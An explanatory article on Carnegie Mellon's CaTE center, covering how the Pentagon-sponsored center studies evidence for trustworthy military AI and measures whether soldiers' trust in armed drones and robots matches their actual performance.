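# The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

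## What the center is, who pays for it and what it was asked to do

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) is a research center for military artificial intelligence. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US government-funded research and development center run by Carnegie Mellon University, launched it in 2023 with the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (OUSD(R&E)), which sponsors CaTE. The center's two linked tasks are to work out how to produce evidence that an AI system deserves trust before the military fields it, and to measure whether its operators trust it about as much as it deserves, which is roughly what "calibrated trust" means.

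A soldier can trust an automated system too much and miss its errors, or trust it too little and leave it unused. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of the research, Lee and See give civilian examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

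*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for defense testers, describes a military case, the Patriot air defense system. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied aircrew. The operators had the time and the means to see that these aircraft were not missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it. Testing before the war had also been limited. The Army ran a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft, and hundreds of simulated trajectories, whereas the war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. Razin and Alexander say that many factors contributed. Two of them, too little evidence about the system and more trust in it than the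 evidence supported, correspond to CaTE's two tasks.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Razin and Alexander report more than a hundred academic definitions of trust in technology, and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition is a good place to start, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses it too.

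Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance, meaning what the person actually does with the system, is the behavior. An operator can trust an automatic mode and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence affect behavior too. An evaluator therefore can't work out how much soldiers trusted a drone from usage logs alone, or be sure that soldiers who score high on a trust questionnaire would use it under fire.

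Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that:

1. when people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well;
2. when people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things;
3. the people who are supposed to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

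The third condition depends on the user as well as the technology. A self-driving car fails it if the driver must sometimes act suddenly after hours of boredom, however well the car drives the rest of the time. Tate also cites AI tools for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but in clinical practice raised costs without improving detection. One proposed explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, which could also make soldiers' trust harder to measure in a laboratory.

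Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust is trust that falls short of them. (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but the National Academies cite evidence that distrust is a separate attitude rather than the low end of trust.) Trust can also have poor *resolution*, where a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust, or poor *specificity*, where the person does not distinguish between the system's functions. A soldier with specific trust might rely on a drone to hold its course but doubt that it can pick out a target.

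More trust is therefore not always better. Razin and Alexander warn against designing systems to maximize trust, and note that vendors generally have an interest in doing so. They also stress that trustworthiness depends on the goal, the environment and the level of risk. The right amount of trust on a test range could therefore be wrong elsewhere.

Calibration also has limits as a goal. The National Academies conclude that it is not enough on its own, and point to conflicting results on whether it improves the performance of a person and a machine working together. Calibration makes no difference if the two tend to do well and badly on the same cases, presumably because the person who correctly doubts the machine has nothing better to offer. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than a human at a task if this frees the human for something more important.

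Tate calls a system "assured" when the authorities who regulate its use have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit that use in specified contexts. A commander deciding whether to deploy a system needs assurance, while the aim for an operator is appropriate reliance, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as testing. Tate objects to talk of "building in" trust because it blurs these two needs, and because design and testing alone cannot meet both. CaTE's remit covers both needs, so its work on each is best judged separately.

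### The founding and the money

The Defense Department had already committed to this kind of work in its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, whose second tenet is "warfighter trust." *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text of the tenet. It calls for education and training, and for a framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. TEVV covers the activities that show whether a system meets its specification and serves its purpose.

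Kim Sablon, OUSD(R&E)'s principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, described the new center at a defense industry conference in August 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*, the Pentagon was allotting about $20 million to what it then called a pilot, which was due to launch before fiscal 2023 ended on September 30. Sablon said the work would certainly continue through fiscal 2024, but she could only hope that the 2025 budgets would sustain it.

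This was a small sum next to what the military was spending on the systems themselves. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*, a report from the same conference, mentions an Air Force request of $5.8 billion over five years, nearly 300 times as much, for uncrewed, AI-run aircraft to support crewed ones. The day before Sablon spoke, the deputy secretary of defense had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Yet the following April, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reported that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI.

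Sablon wanted a consortium because the people who would have to agree on such standards worked in different communities. Researchers develop a system, testers evaluate it, and acquisition staff buy it. She told DefenseScoop that all three had to work together on the hard problems of verification and validation. The plan also included companies, since they need to know which standards their products have to meet. She also wanted the methods to cover different kinds of teams, from one person with one machine to larger groups of people and machines, and to account for how each team divides the work.

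Tate's paper gives another reason to involve testers early. The machine's role in any human-machine team has to be built into its hardware and software, so later changes to training or the interface cannot in general fix a bad choice. If testers learn only at the end that operators misjudge a system, much of the problem may already be built in.

### Four lines of work

A 2024 Pentagon briefing, the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies' *Cognitive Autonomy*, has a slide that divides CaTE's work into four parts:

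- **A metrics framework.** Standards, methods and processes for providing evidence for assurance and for calibrating trust.
- **Experiments with warfighters.** Prototypes and simulations, with military users taking part, from which to derive requirements for trust and performance.
- **Workforce and education.** Certification and degree programs in the testing and evaluation of responsible AI.
- **Ethics and security by design.** A development pipeline that can withstand both inadvertent bias and hostile action, along with what the slide calls "operationalizing value alignment."

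The first two lines of work are the easiest to trace in public documents. The metrics framework includes the *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness* (Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), which covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), which covers preparing training data. The experiments with warfighters include the Army studies that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe, which involved 114 soldiers. These studies roughly follow Sablon's 2023 proposal to start with tabletop exercises and use the results to design simulations.

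The other two lines are harder to match to specific work. Sablon told DefenseScoop in 2023 that her office had begun talking to local academic institutions about degree and certification programs, and that a public call for proposals would follow. The 2024 slide repeats the aim without naming a program. The data curation work arguably addresses part of the ethics and security line, since it partly concerns whether a model performs equally well across different kinds of cases, but that falls short of a pipeline that resists bias and attack.

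### The institute and its partners

The Defense Department established the SEI in 1984, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and the institute began operations early the next year. Its original purpose was to bring engineering discipline to how the military creates and buys software. Paul Nielsen, its director when CaTE began, described a similar aim for its AI Division in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement, saying it should turn AI development from one-off custom work into something repeatable and reliable. Matt Gaston directs the division, and INSA's speaker profile, *Dr. Matt Gaston*, credits him with helping to found "AI engineering" as a discipline through a National AI Engineering Initiative. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* lists leading a national AI engineering effort for defense among the SEI's current roles.

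Nielsen said this background made the SEI well placed to support the center. The division also has an AI for Autonomy Lab. According to an SEI job advertisement, *Senior Autonomous Systems Research Scientist*, the lab studies AI-enabled autonomous systems in high-stakes environments, a subject close to CaTE's.

Carnegie Mellon says that CaTE works with all the military branches and with partners in industry and academia. The partners with a documented role are fewer:

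- **OUSD(R&E)** sponsors the center, and Sablon set out its aims.
- **The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory**, part of the Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, develops ways to measure soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons.
- **The US Military Academy at West Point** supplied experts from its Future Applied Systems Team, who advised the Army laboratory on its first questionnaire.
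- **The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory** works on data. Three of its researchers, Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes (2024), in *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge the SEI's support, and all three are among the nine authors of the CaTE data report.

The role of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) is less certain. Sablon said in 2023 that she had been working very closely with it. Testing and evaluation were part of its mission too, and she saw an opportunity for it to take the standards "to the next level." She was describing an office she hoped would take over the work later, more than a partner with an assigned task.

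Carnegie Mellon also calls CaTE the first such hub led by a nongovernmental organization, but does not say which other hubs it has in mind. "Nongovernmental" needs qualifying, since the Defense Department established the SEI and pays for the center. Still, a university institute does not have a vendor's interest in making its own product look trustworthy, which is some advantage given Razin and Alexander's warning about vendors.

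### Where the center stands

The clearest signs of the center's activity are two publications from 2025. The weapons guidebook is dated April 11, and Clemens-Sewall and colleagues posted the data curation report on August 20. The August report is the latest dated evidence found of the center's work, and by December 2026 it was more than fifteen months old. Publications often appear after the work is done, so the report shows that the center was producing results in 2025 but is weak evidence of whether it still has staff or money.

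The center's funding after fiscal 2024 is unclear. Sablon had only expressed a hope for the 2025 budgets, and no confirmed figure for later years has surfaced. In 2025, Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that they were still collecting and analyzing their soldier data. They said "future funding for the CaTE effort" would support a full interpretation, but gave no amount or date.

The people around the center and the name of its sponsoring office have been changing too. Sablon still held her post in August 2024, according to OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024), and Mezzacappa and colleagues cite a 2025 Pentagon robotics strategy under her name. It is uncertain whether she still holds the post. Her office now uses the name Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and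 CEO* (2026) announced on November 2 that Carnegie Mellon had chosen Jason M. Brown as the SEI's next director and chief executive, the post Nielsen held when the center began.

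## Building and testing a system so that trust in it is justified

A machine learning model learns its behavior from examples, so whether it deserves trust depends partly on choices a team makes about data long before any test. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI*, the center's August 2025 report, covers those choices. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues wrote it for teams that design or develop AI-enabled systems, especially their data scientists. They lay out a sequence of core steps, with parallel paths where a team has to choose between methods. For each step they give strengths, weaknesses, preconditions and outcomes, and they point to open-source tools. The methods come from existing academic literature, and the report's main contribution is to select and order them.

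The thinking behind this approach is easiest to follow in the 2024 paper on domain knowledge. Clemens-Sewall and two other Johns Hopkins researchers, who also co-wrote the report, wrote the paper and thank three of the report's other authors for reading early versions. The paper doesn't name the center, but it deals with the same phase of development.

### What the data has to represent

In the 2024 paper, data curation means turning an existing dataset into one that is ready for training a model. It starts after someone has collected and labeled the data, and it ends when training ends. Data scientists clean the data, transform it, and split it into a training set, from which the model learns, and a validation set, on which they check the model. They often work with data that someone gathered for another purpose.

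Clemens-Sewall and colleagues offer what they call an actionable definition of trustworthiness. Under it, a system is trustworthy only if its developers have optimized it for the "true distribution" of inputs, meaning the mix of cases in the field, which can be very different from the mix in the dataset. Carol Smith (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, a guide for Navy acquisition teams, gives an example from the SEI, where she works. Researchers there found that a vision system trained to identify tanks in a lush landscape was no use for identifying them in a desert.

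The 2024 paper describes a data point as a list of *m* features, which the model receives as input (say, the pixels of a photo of a ship), and *l* labels, which it has to predict (military or civilian). An ideal data point would have *p* further entries for everything else about the ship that might matter, and *p* is far larger than *m*. One such entry is whether the ship has fishing nets. In some photos the nets are visible, so the pixels carry that information indirectly. In photos from another angle the nets are out of view, and the model may mislabel the ship for a reason that the dataset doesn't record.

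This limits what any later test can show. Suppose a team has data only from tropical seas, but the system will be used in the Arctic Ocean. None of the data shows sea ice, so the team can measure performance only on ice-free scenes. If a fifth of the Arctic scenes have ice (a figure made up for illustration) and the model gets 95% of the ice-free ones right, its accuracy in the Arctic could be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

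The definition is incomplete for a weapon because it sets no minimum level of performance. A model can be the best a team could get from its data and still be too poor to use. The definition also assumes a fairly stable distribution, but an enemy who learns which inputs the model handles badly will produce more of them. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues themselves call their condition necessary but not sufficient, and they point out that secrecy in military work may keep developers from knowing the true distribution at all.

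### Asking the people who know the field

Data scientists rarely know enough about ships or missiles to judge whether a dataset is representative. The core of the 2024 paper is therefore a list of twelve questions for them to put to subject matter experts:

- **Four about the task.** What is it, how do people do it now, which limitations of the current approach will the system address, and how will users measure performance?
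- **Five about the data.** Do the instruments introduce systematic noise? What does a missing value mean? Which values are possible? Which features would a human expert use? Across which characteristics does performance have to hold up?
- **Three about the gap between the data and the field.** Which inputs does the data not cover, which are more or less common than in the data, and do the labels match the right answers in use?

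Even basic questions can change how a team judges a result. A document classifier's accuracy might look poor until the team learns that human experts do worse on the same documents, or look good until the team learns that the errors are in the categories that matter most. The paper also recommends that the experts learn some data science in return, so that they can object when a proposed fix makes no sense in their field.

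The question about missing values illustrates how a step works. It would apply to a hypothetical dataset of ships in which some records have no transponder signal.

1. The data scientist counts and plots the gaps to see whether they follow a pattern.
2. She asks the expert what a gap means. Perhaps nobody measured the value, or nobody recorded it, or the gap stands for a negative result. Here the crew may have switched the transponder off, which warships presumably do more often than ferries.
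3. If the gaps are rare and completely random, she can drop the affected records, or drop the feature.
4. If the team needs those records, she tries out ways to fill the gaps (imputation). She can use the average or the most common value, copy the value from a similar record, or train a second model to predict it.
5. She shows the expert the candidate methods, with examples of what each does to individual records.

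Each method of imputation, or filling in missing data, has drawbacks, though experts can review regression and nearest-neighbor models more easily than neural networks. Filling in a missing *label* probably won't help the model. Imputation is supposed to keep gaps from influencing the model, but the more gaps there are, the more the choice of method can affect the data. In the ship example, filling in a typical signal would also hide the fact that the transponder was silent, which is useful information.

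The question about characteristics borrows from research on fairness. That research usually asks whether a model treats people of different races or sexes alike, and Clemens-Sewall and colleagues extend it to anything the user cares about, such as ship type. Suppose that a model predicts a ship's country of origin, and the user wants it to treat military and civilian ships alike. The paper gives three definitions of "alike":

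- **Equal opportunity:** among ships that really come from country A, the model identifies the same share correctly whether they are military or civilian.
- **Equalized odds:** the rates of wrong answers also match, given the true country.
- **Demographic parity:** the model assigns country A to the same share of military ships as of civilian ships, whatever the truth.

The choice of definition matters a lot. If 80% of the military ships in an area come from country A, but only 40% of the civilian ships do, a model that never makes a mistake satisfies the first two definitions and fails the third, demographic parity. Forcing it to satisfy demographic parity would make it worse at identifying ships. In the paper, an expert or decision maker chooses the definition, which is sensible, but that person needs to understand this trade-off.

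Testing uses the answers to the last three questions directly. One example in the paper is a dataset with equal numbers of military and civilian ships, for use in waters where 70% of ships are military. If a model recognizes 70% of military ships and 98% of civilian ones (again, made-up figures), it scores 84% on the even dataset but only about 78% in those waters. One remedy is rejection sampling, which here means leaving out civilian images at random until the validation set has the same 70-to-30 mix. From 500 images of each kind, the team would keep all the military ones and about 214 of the civilian ones.

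The 70/30 figure has to come from records or from an expert's estimate. For estimates, the paper recommends the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a tool for collecting experts' estimates and how unsure they are of them. Experts can make these estimates only for features that mean something to a person. They can't estimate, for example, how often one coordinate of an image's numerical encoding will take a particular value in the Arctic.

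Labels can also be wrong. For example, the people who labeled the photos may have tended to call borderline ships civilian when the navy would call them military. After showing the experts the cases closest to the model's threshold, the data scientist can adjust it so that the model classifies more ships as military. In a weapon, this change could affect how certain the system must be about a target before attacking, so the data scientist should not decide alone.

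### What a weapon has to satisfy

The center's LAWS guidebook, by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice, offers recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine learning models. Once someone activates these weapons, they can select and attack targets without further human action. The guidebook addresses operators' trust as well as the system's trustworthiness, so it covers both of the center's tasks.

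The binding rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have to go through rigorous verification and validation, and then through realistic developmental testing (while engineers are still building the system) and operational testing (in realistic conditions of use). Together with training and doctrine, this has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

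- functions as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- completes an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else breaks off or asks the operator;
- is robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

The first of these supplies what the data paper's definition lacks, an opponent who changes the inputs on purpose.

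The directive also requires the interface to show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this last requirement was new in 2023 and connects it to the opacity of deep learning. These requirements should help operators calibrate their trust, but the directive's policy section doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

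Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, and so are some defensive systems, probably including Patriot, that engage incoming materiel under an operator's supervision. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements.

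The policy section does not quantify "sufficient confidence", and a numerical standard could require a lot of testing. Suppose the Pentagon wanted 95% confidence that a weapon would wrongly attack in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need this chance to fall below 5%, which takes about 30,000 encounters without an error. The Army's testing of Patriot before the 2003 war included hundreds of simulated trajectories, but 300 encounters without an error would only rule out error rates above about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the test encounters resemble the real ones, so the problem of the true distribution applies here too.

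Scharre also points out that in the earlier version of the directive, testing would "ensure" these results, while the 2023 version requires only sufficient confidence. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure that a weapon will behave as intended.

The directive may soon change. As of March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated its latest update to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 then required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but no new text has surfaced. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the department would mitigate the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. CSIS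 wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. If the Pentagon agreed, many more programs might have to meet the testing requirements.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, and work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. That official's office, OUSD(R&E), sponsors CaTE and includes the testing directorate that produced two guidebooks in 2025.

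The first, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, came out in February 2025. It lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing during development will be critical, along with human-systems integration, human-machine teaming and emergent behavior (roughly, behavior that nobody designed in). This is largely because developers and the people working out how the military will employ the system can still use the results to change it, which avoids costly rework. This reasoning is close to Tate's argument for involving testers early.

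The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. While its testers were still writing the guidebook, the department said it was meant to provide "focused guidance and recommended practices". The same directorate also sponsors a project that collects lessons on testing autonomy from NASA, the standards agency NIST, companies and universities, and helps individual programs apply them.

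The data curation work and the February guidebook are mostly for different people. Clemens-Sewall and colleagues explain to data scientists how to prepare the data and what to ask, while the guidebook lists areas for test staff to examine. Testers could also use the answers to the twelve questions as a starting point for judging whether a validation score is meaningful. It is unclear how much the center influenced the Pentagon's guidebooks. A shared sponsor makes some influence plausible, but the term "calibrated trust" is weak evidence of it, because researchers were writing about the calibration of trust two decades earlier.

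### Scores, checklists and user trials

A program manager choosing between two systems would probably want a trustworthiness score, with good reason. Large AI models are hard to examine, and users need a short account of when a system is fit to use. Developers need to know which of its properties are lagging. Separate scores for properties such as security and robustness would serve both groups better than a single total, in which a strong result on one could hide a weak result on another.

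Checklists are a simpler tool. Pomales (2025) presented a set of them for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. One is for assessing how rigorous a program's derived requirements are and how they will make the system more trustworthy. Derived requirements are the detailed ones that a program office works out from its top-level requirements. The checklist's items include whether the requirements contain privacy protections based on law and whether the team updates them as the design evolves. A checklist like this can catch an omission before there is anything to test. But it only checks documents, so a program could satisfy every item and still produce a model that fails at its task, such as finding a tank in the desert.

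Carol Smith puts more weight on what users find. She called a 2024 talk *Letting Go of the Numbers*, and her 2025 advice to Navy buyers relies on trials instead of a score. Buyers give a prototype to its intended users, in their normal working environment and with only a short introduction. The users should be able to do the core tasks, interpret the output and tell whether the system is working properly. If they can't, or if the system seems untrustworthy to them, Smith tells buyers to drop it and move on to the next one. She calls this part of the assessment "subjective by design" because users typically discover the failures, and the aim is to find them as early as possible.

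It is an easy way to find problems that nobody thought to measure. It is weaker as evidence of trustworthiness, because users' judgments partly reflect how much they trust the system, and they could come to trust one that is fluent and usually right. Smith warns that people with very high expectations may decide that oversight is unnecessary. A short trial is also unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in several thousand cases. Smith says her guidance is not appropriate for extremely high-risk systems such as robotics or weapons, so it isn't an argument against counting errors in those systems.

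### Advice and pass marks

The center's data report and LAWS guidebook are guidance, as are the Pentagon's two guidebooks, so a program can ignore them without breaking any rule. A standard with pass criteria is stricter. It sets what testers measure, how they measure it and the lowest acceptable result, but it matters only if someone can stop a program that falls short. Directive 3000.09 is binding and names officials who can refuse approval, but the phrase "sufficient confidence" leaves them to judge how much evidence is enough. Thresholds of the kind the directive tells the under secretary to oversee would leave them less discretion. The center's methods could help set those thresholds, though only the department can make them compulsory.

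The directive's binding rules can be waived, and Congress has passed a provision on notification of those waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a defense bill that would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. That would make poor test results harder to hide, but lawmakers would still need an agreed minimum to compare them with.

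## Measuring whether operators trust a system as much as it deserves

For its second task, measuring operators' trust, CaTE turned to the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory. Mezzacappa and colleagues describe the resulting study of 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. In the abstract on the publisher's website, they give the number as "over 80", which is roughly the total without the drone demonstration and the live fire.

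### Six events with soldiers

The events took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Mezzacappa's 2025 conference talk, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*. Most involved lethal drones, armed four-legged robots, or both.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Played out two infantry attacks, first without robots, then with the robots projected for 2030 and 2040 | Trust questionnaires and focus groups after each scenario |
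| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | A trust questionnaire after each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated lethal drone and armed quadruped | Performance, reliance, trust surveys and a focus group |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Recordings, plus trust questionnaires at four points from 11 members of a platoon that used the drone |
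| Engineering event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises | Trust questionnaires before training, after training and after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone, and 6 trained with an armed quadruped | Trust questionnaires before training, after training and after hands-on use |

The laboratory later reused the tabletop scenarios in the virtual environment and built in errors that operators and machines had made in the tabletop and force-on-force exercises. This is probably the best feature of the program, since a simulation that includes real failures gives soldiers something to be wary of. The tabletop questionnaires are weaker evidence about trust because the players rated imagined machines, such as the eight armed quadrupeds and ten lethal drones in the 2040 scenarios, and could not see them break down.

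Researchers also spent a month with soldiers and commanders, from before their training on the new equipment until after the force-on-force exercises. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped cameras to the operators, and filmed the planning, the missions and the reviews afterwards. They wanted to learn what trust in an autonomous weapon means to a soldier before deciding how to measure it.

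The live fire event ended when all three drones had broken. The quadruped also malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers could zero the weapon (adjust the sights so that it hits where they aim) and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point on soldiers' trust. The breakdowns are also evidence about trustworthiness, so if the soldiers trusted the drones less afterwards, they had good reason to.

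It isn't known whether they did. The 2025 paper describes the methods but gives no trust scores from any event, and the team was still analyzing the data. No fuller analysis appears to have been published since. The laboratory was still active in May 2026, when Barth (2026) profiled it for the Army and wrote that it combines performance data, soldiers' feedback and physiological measurements.

### A questionnaire for weapons

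Researchers had already validated several questionnaires on trust in automation and robots. The laboratory planned to use some of these but also wrote its own, because the people in the validation studies were mostly civilians, or young service members with little experience of military operations. The existing questions were also too general to capture what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, where the stress is greater and mistakes can be fatal.

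With advice from West Point, the team wrote questions that let soldiers choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" and explain each choice. The questions covered actions that could lead to casualties, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding fire on friendly troops, and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. The answer formats were a scale from 1 to 5, true or false, and short written answers.

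The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If soldiers who agree that a drone follows the mission plan also tend to agree that it works properly, a single underlying attitude, or *factor*, may explain both answers. A question's *loading* is the strength and direction of its link to the factor. In a good trust questionnaire, the groups should make sense as trust or as parts of it. Using responses from the force-on-force, engineering and virtual events, the analysis produced four factors:

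1. following the mission plan, and functionality;
2. negligence or danger of the device;
3. how the device compares with a soldier;
4. an "odd outcome", made up of positive questions about trust that loaded negatively.

Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect that some questions were confusing or double-barreled (asking two things at once). To give a made-up example, a soldier can't answer "The drone is accurate and easy to control" if only half of it is true. In the conference talk, Mezzacappa listed only the first two factors.

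The minus signs on the fourth factor could be harmless, since the direction of a factor is arbitrary in this kind of analysis. It's more worrying that positive questions about trust formed a group separate from the questions about whether the device works. The third factor may simply reflect the decision to ask about battle buddies. Comparing a drone with a human comrade also has little to do with calibration, because a soldier can prefer the comrade and still correctly judge how often the drone succeeds.

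The sample was also small, with 67 participants across the three events, some of whom answered the questionnaire several times. Repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from new people, so a second version of the questionnaire could easily produce different factors.

Older scales also have problems. The most widely used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has seven items on trust and five on distrust. They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse the distrust items and average all 12 into one score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed: either the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot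 said that the sky is brown.

The scale distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust in the car was 4.10 when it drove well and 2.06 when it didn't, on a range of 1 to 7. But a single score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though still not well on every index. The correlation between the two was −0.70, whereas the scale's creators had found about −0.95. In a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) also used a two-factor model of the same scale to reanalyze data on trust in machines.

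The split between trust and distrust matters in practice. A soldier who has never seen a drone may have little of either, while one who has watched three drones break may have little trust and a lot of distrust. More information could help the first soldier, but the second probably needs a better drone. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors may partly result from mixing positive and negative wording. The same could be true of the Army laboratory's factor on negligence and danger, which looks a bit like distrust.

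The laboratory's plan to use established scales alongside its own questions therefore seems right. An established scale allows comparison with other studies, and new questions can address covering fire and fratricide. Calibration also depends on how well the weapon works, which neither kind of question measures.

### From a trust score to calibration

To check calibration, a researcher has to put trust and the system's performance on the same scale. A 4 out of 5 for trust can't be compared directly with a 95% success rate. One simple way around this is to ask operators how often they expect the system to succeed. Even then, an average can mislead, as this invented example shows. (It is an illustration, not the center's formula.)

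| Condition | Actual success | Operator expects | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 70% | −25 |
| Night | 45% | 70% | +25 |
| Average, with equal numbers of tasks | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The operator looks perfectly calibrated on average, but undertrusts the drone by 25 points during the day and overtrusts it by 25 points at night. Suppose the crew could do the same task by hand with 60% success at any hour. An operator who expects the drone to succeed 70% of the time will always use it, and will succeed 70% of the time. An operator who knew the true rates would use the drone during the day, have the crew do the task by hand at night, and succeed 77.5% of the time.

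A researcher therefore has to measure trust and success separately for each condition that matters, which takes many trials. If a drone succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. A soldier who expects 50% and another who expects 80% would both fall within that range, so the researcher couldn't tell which of them was miscalibrated. Narrowing the range to about five points either side of 70% would take roughly 320 trials per condition, which an event that ends when all three drones break is unlikely to provide.

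### Changing how well the system works

Of the events in the Army study, the live fire event still comes closest to a test of calibration. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups, which used the system with different levels of success. If trust tracks performance, the group with the most successful drone should trust it most. If the groups were equal in size, each had six soldiers, so only a large difference in trust would stand out from the ordinary variation between people. Mezzacappa and colleagues don't report the success levels or the groups' trust scores.

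*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. Most commonly, researchers checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. A difference in trust shows that people can tell the systems apart, but they may still trust both too much or both too little. Some researchers measured the correlation between trust and capability, which has a similar weakness, because someone whose expectations were always 20 points too high would have a perfect correlation.

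*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes a more controlled experiment for CAE USA, a military training company. The experiment had no stated connection with CaTE. Its 28 participants, half experienced military pilots and half people with almost no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. In each mission, they had to classify five radar contacts as real air defense targets or decoys and attack only the real targets.

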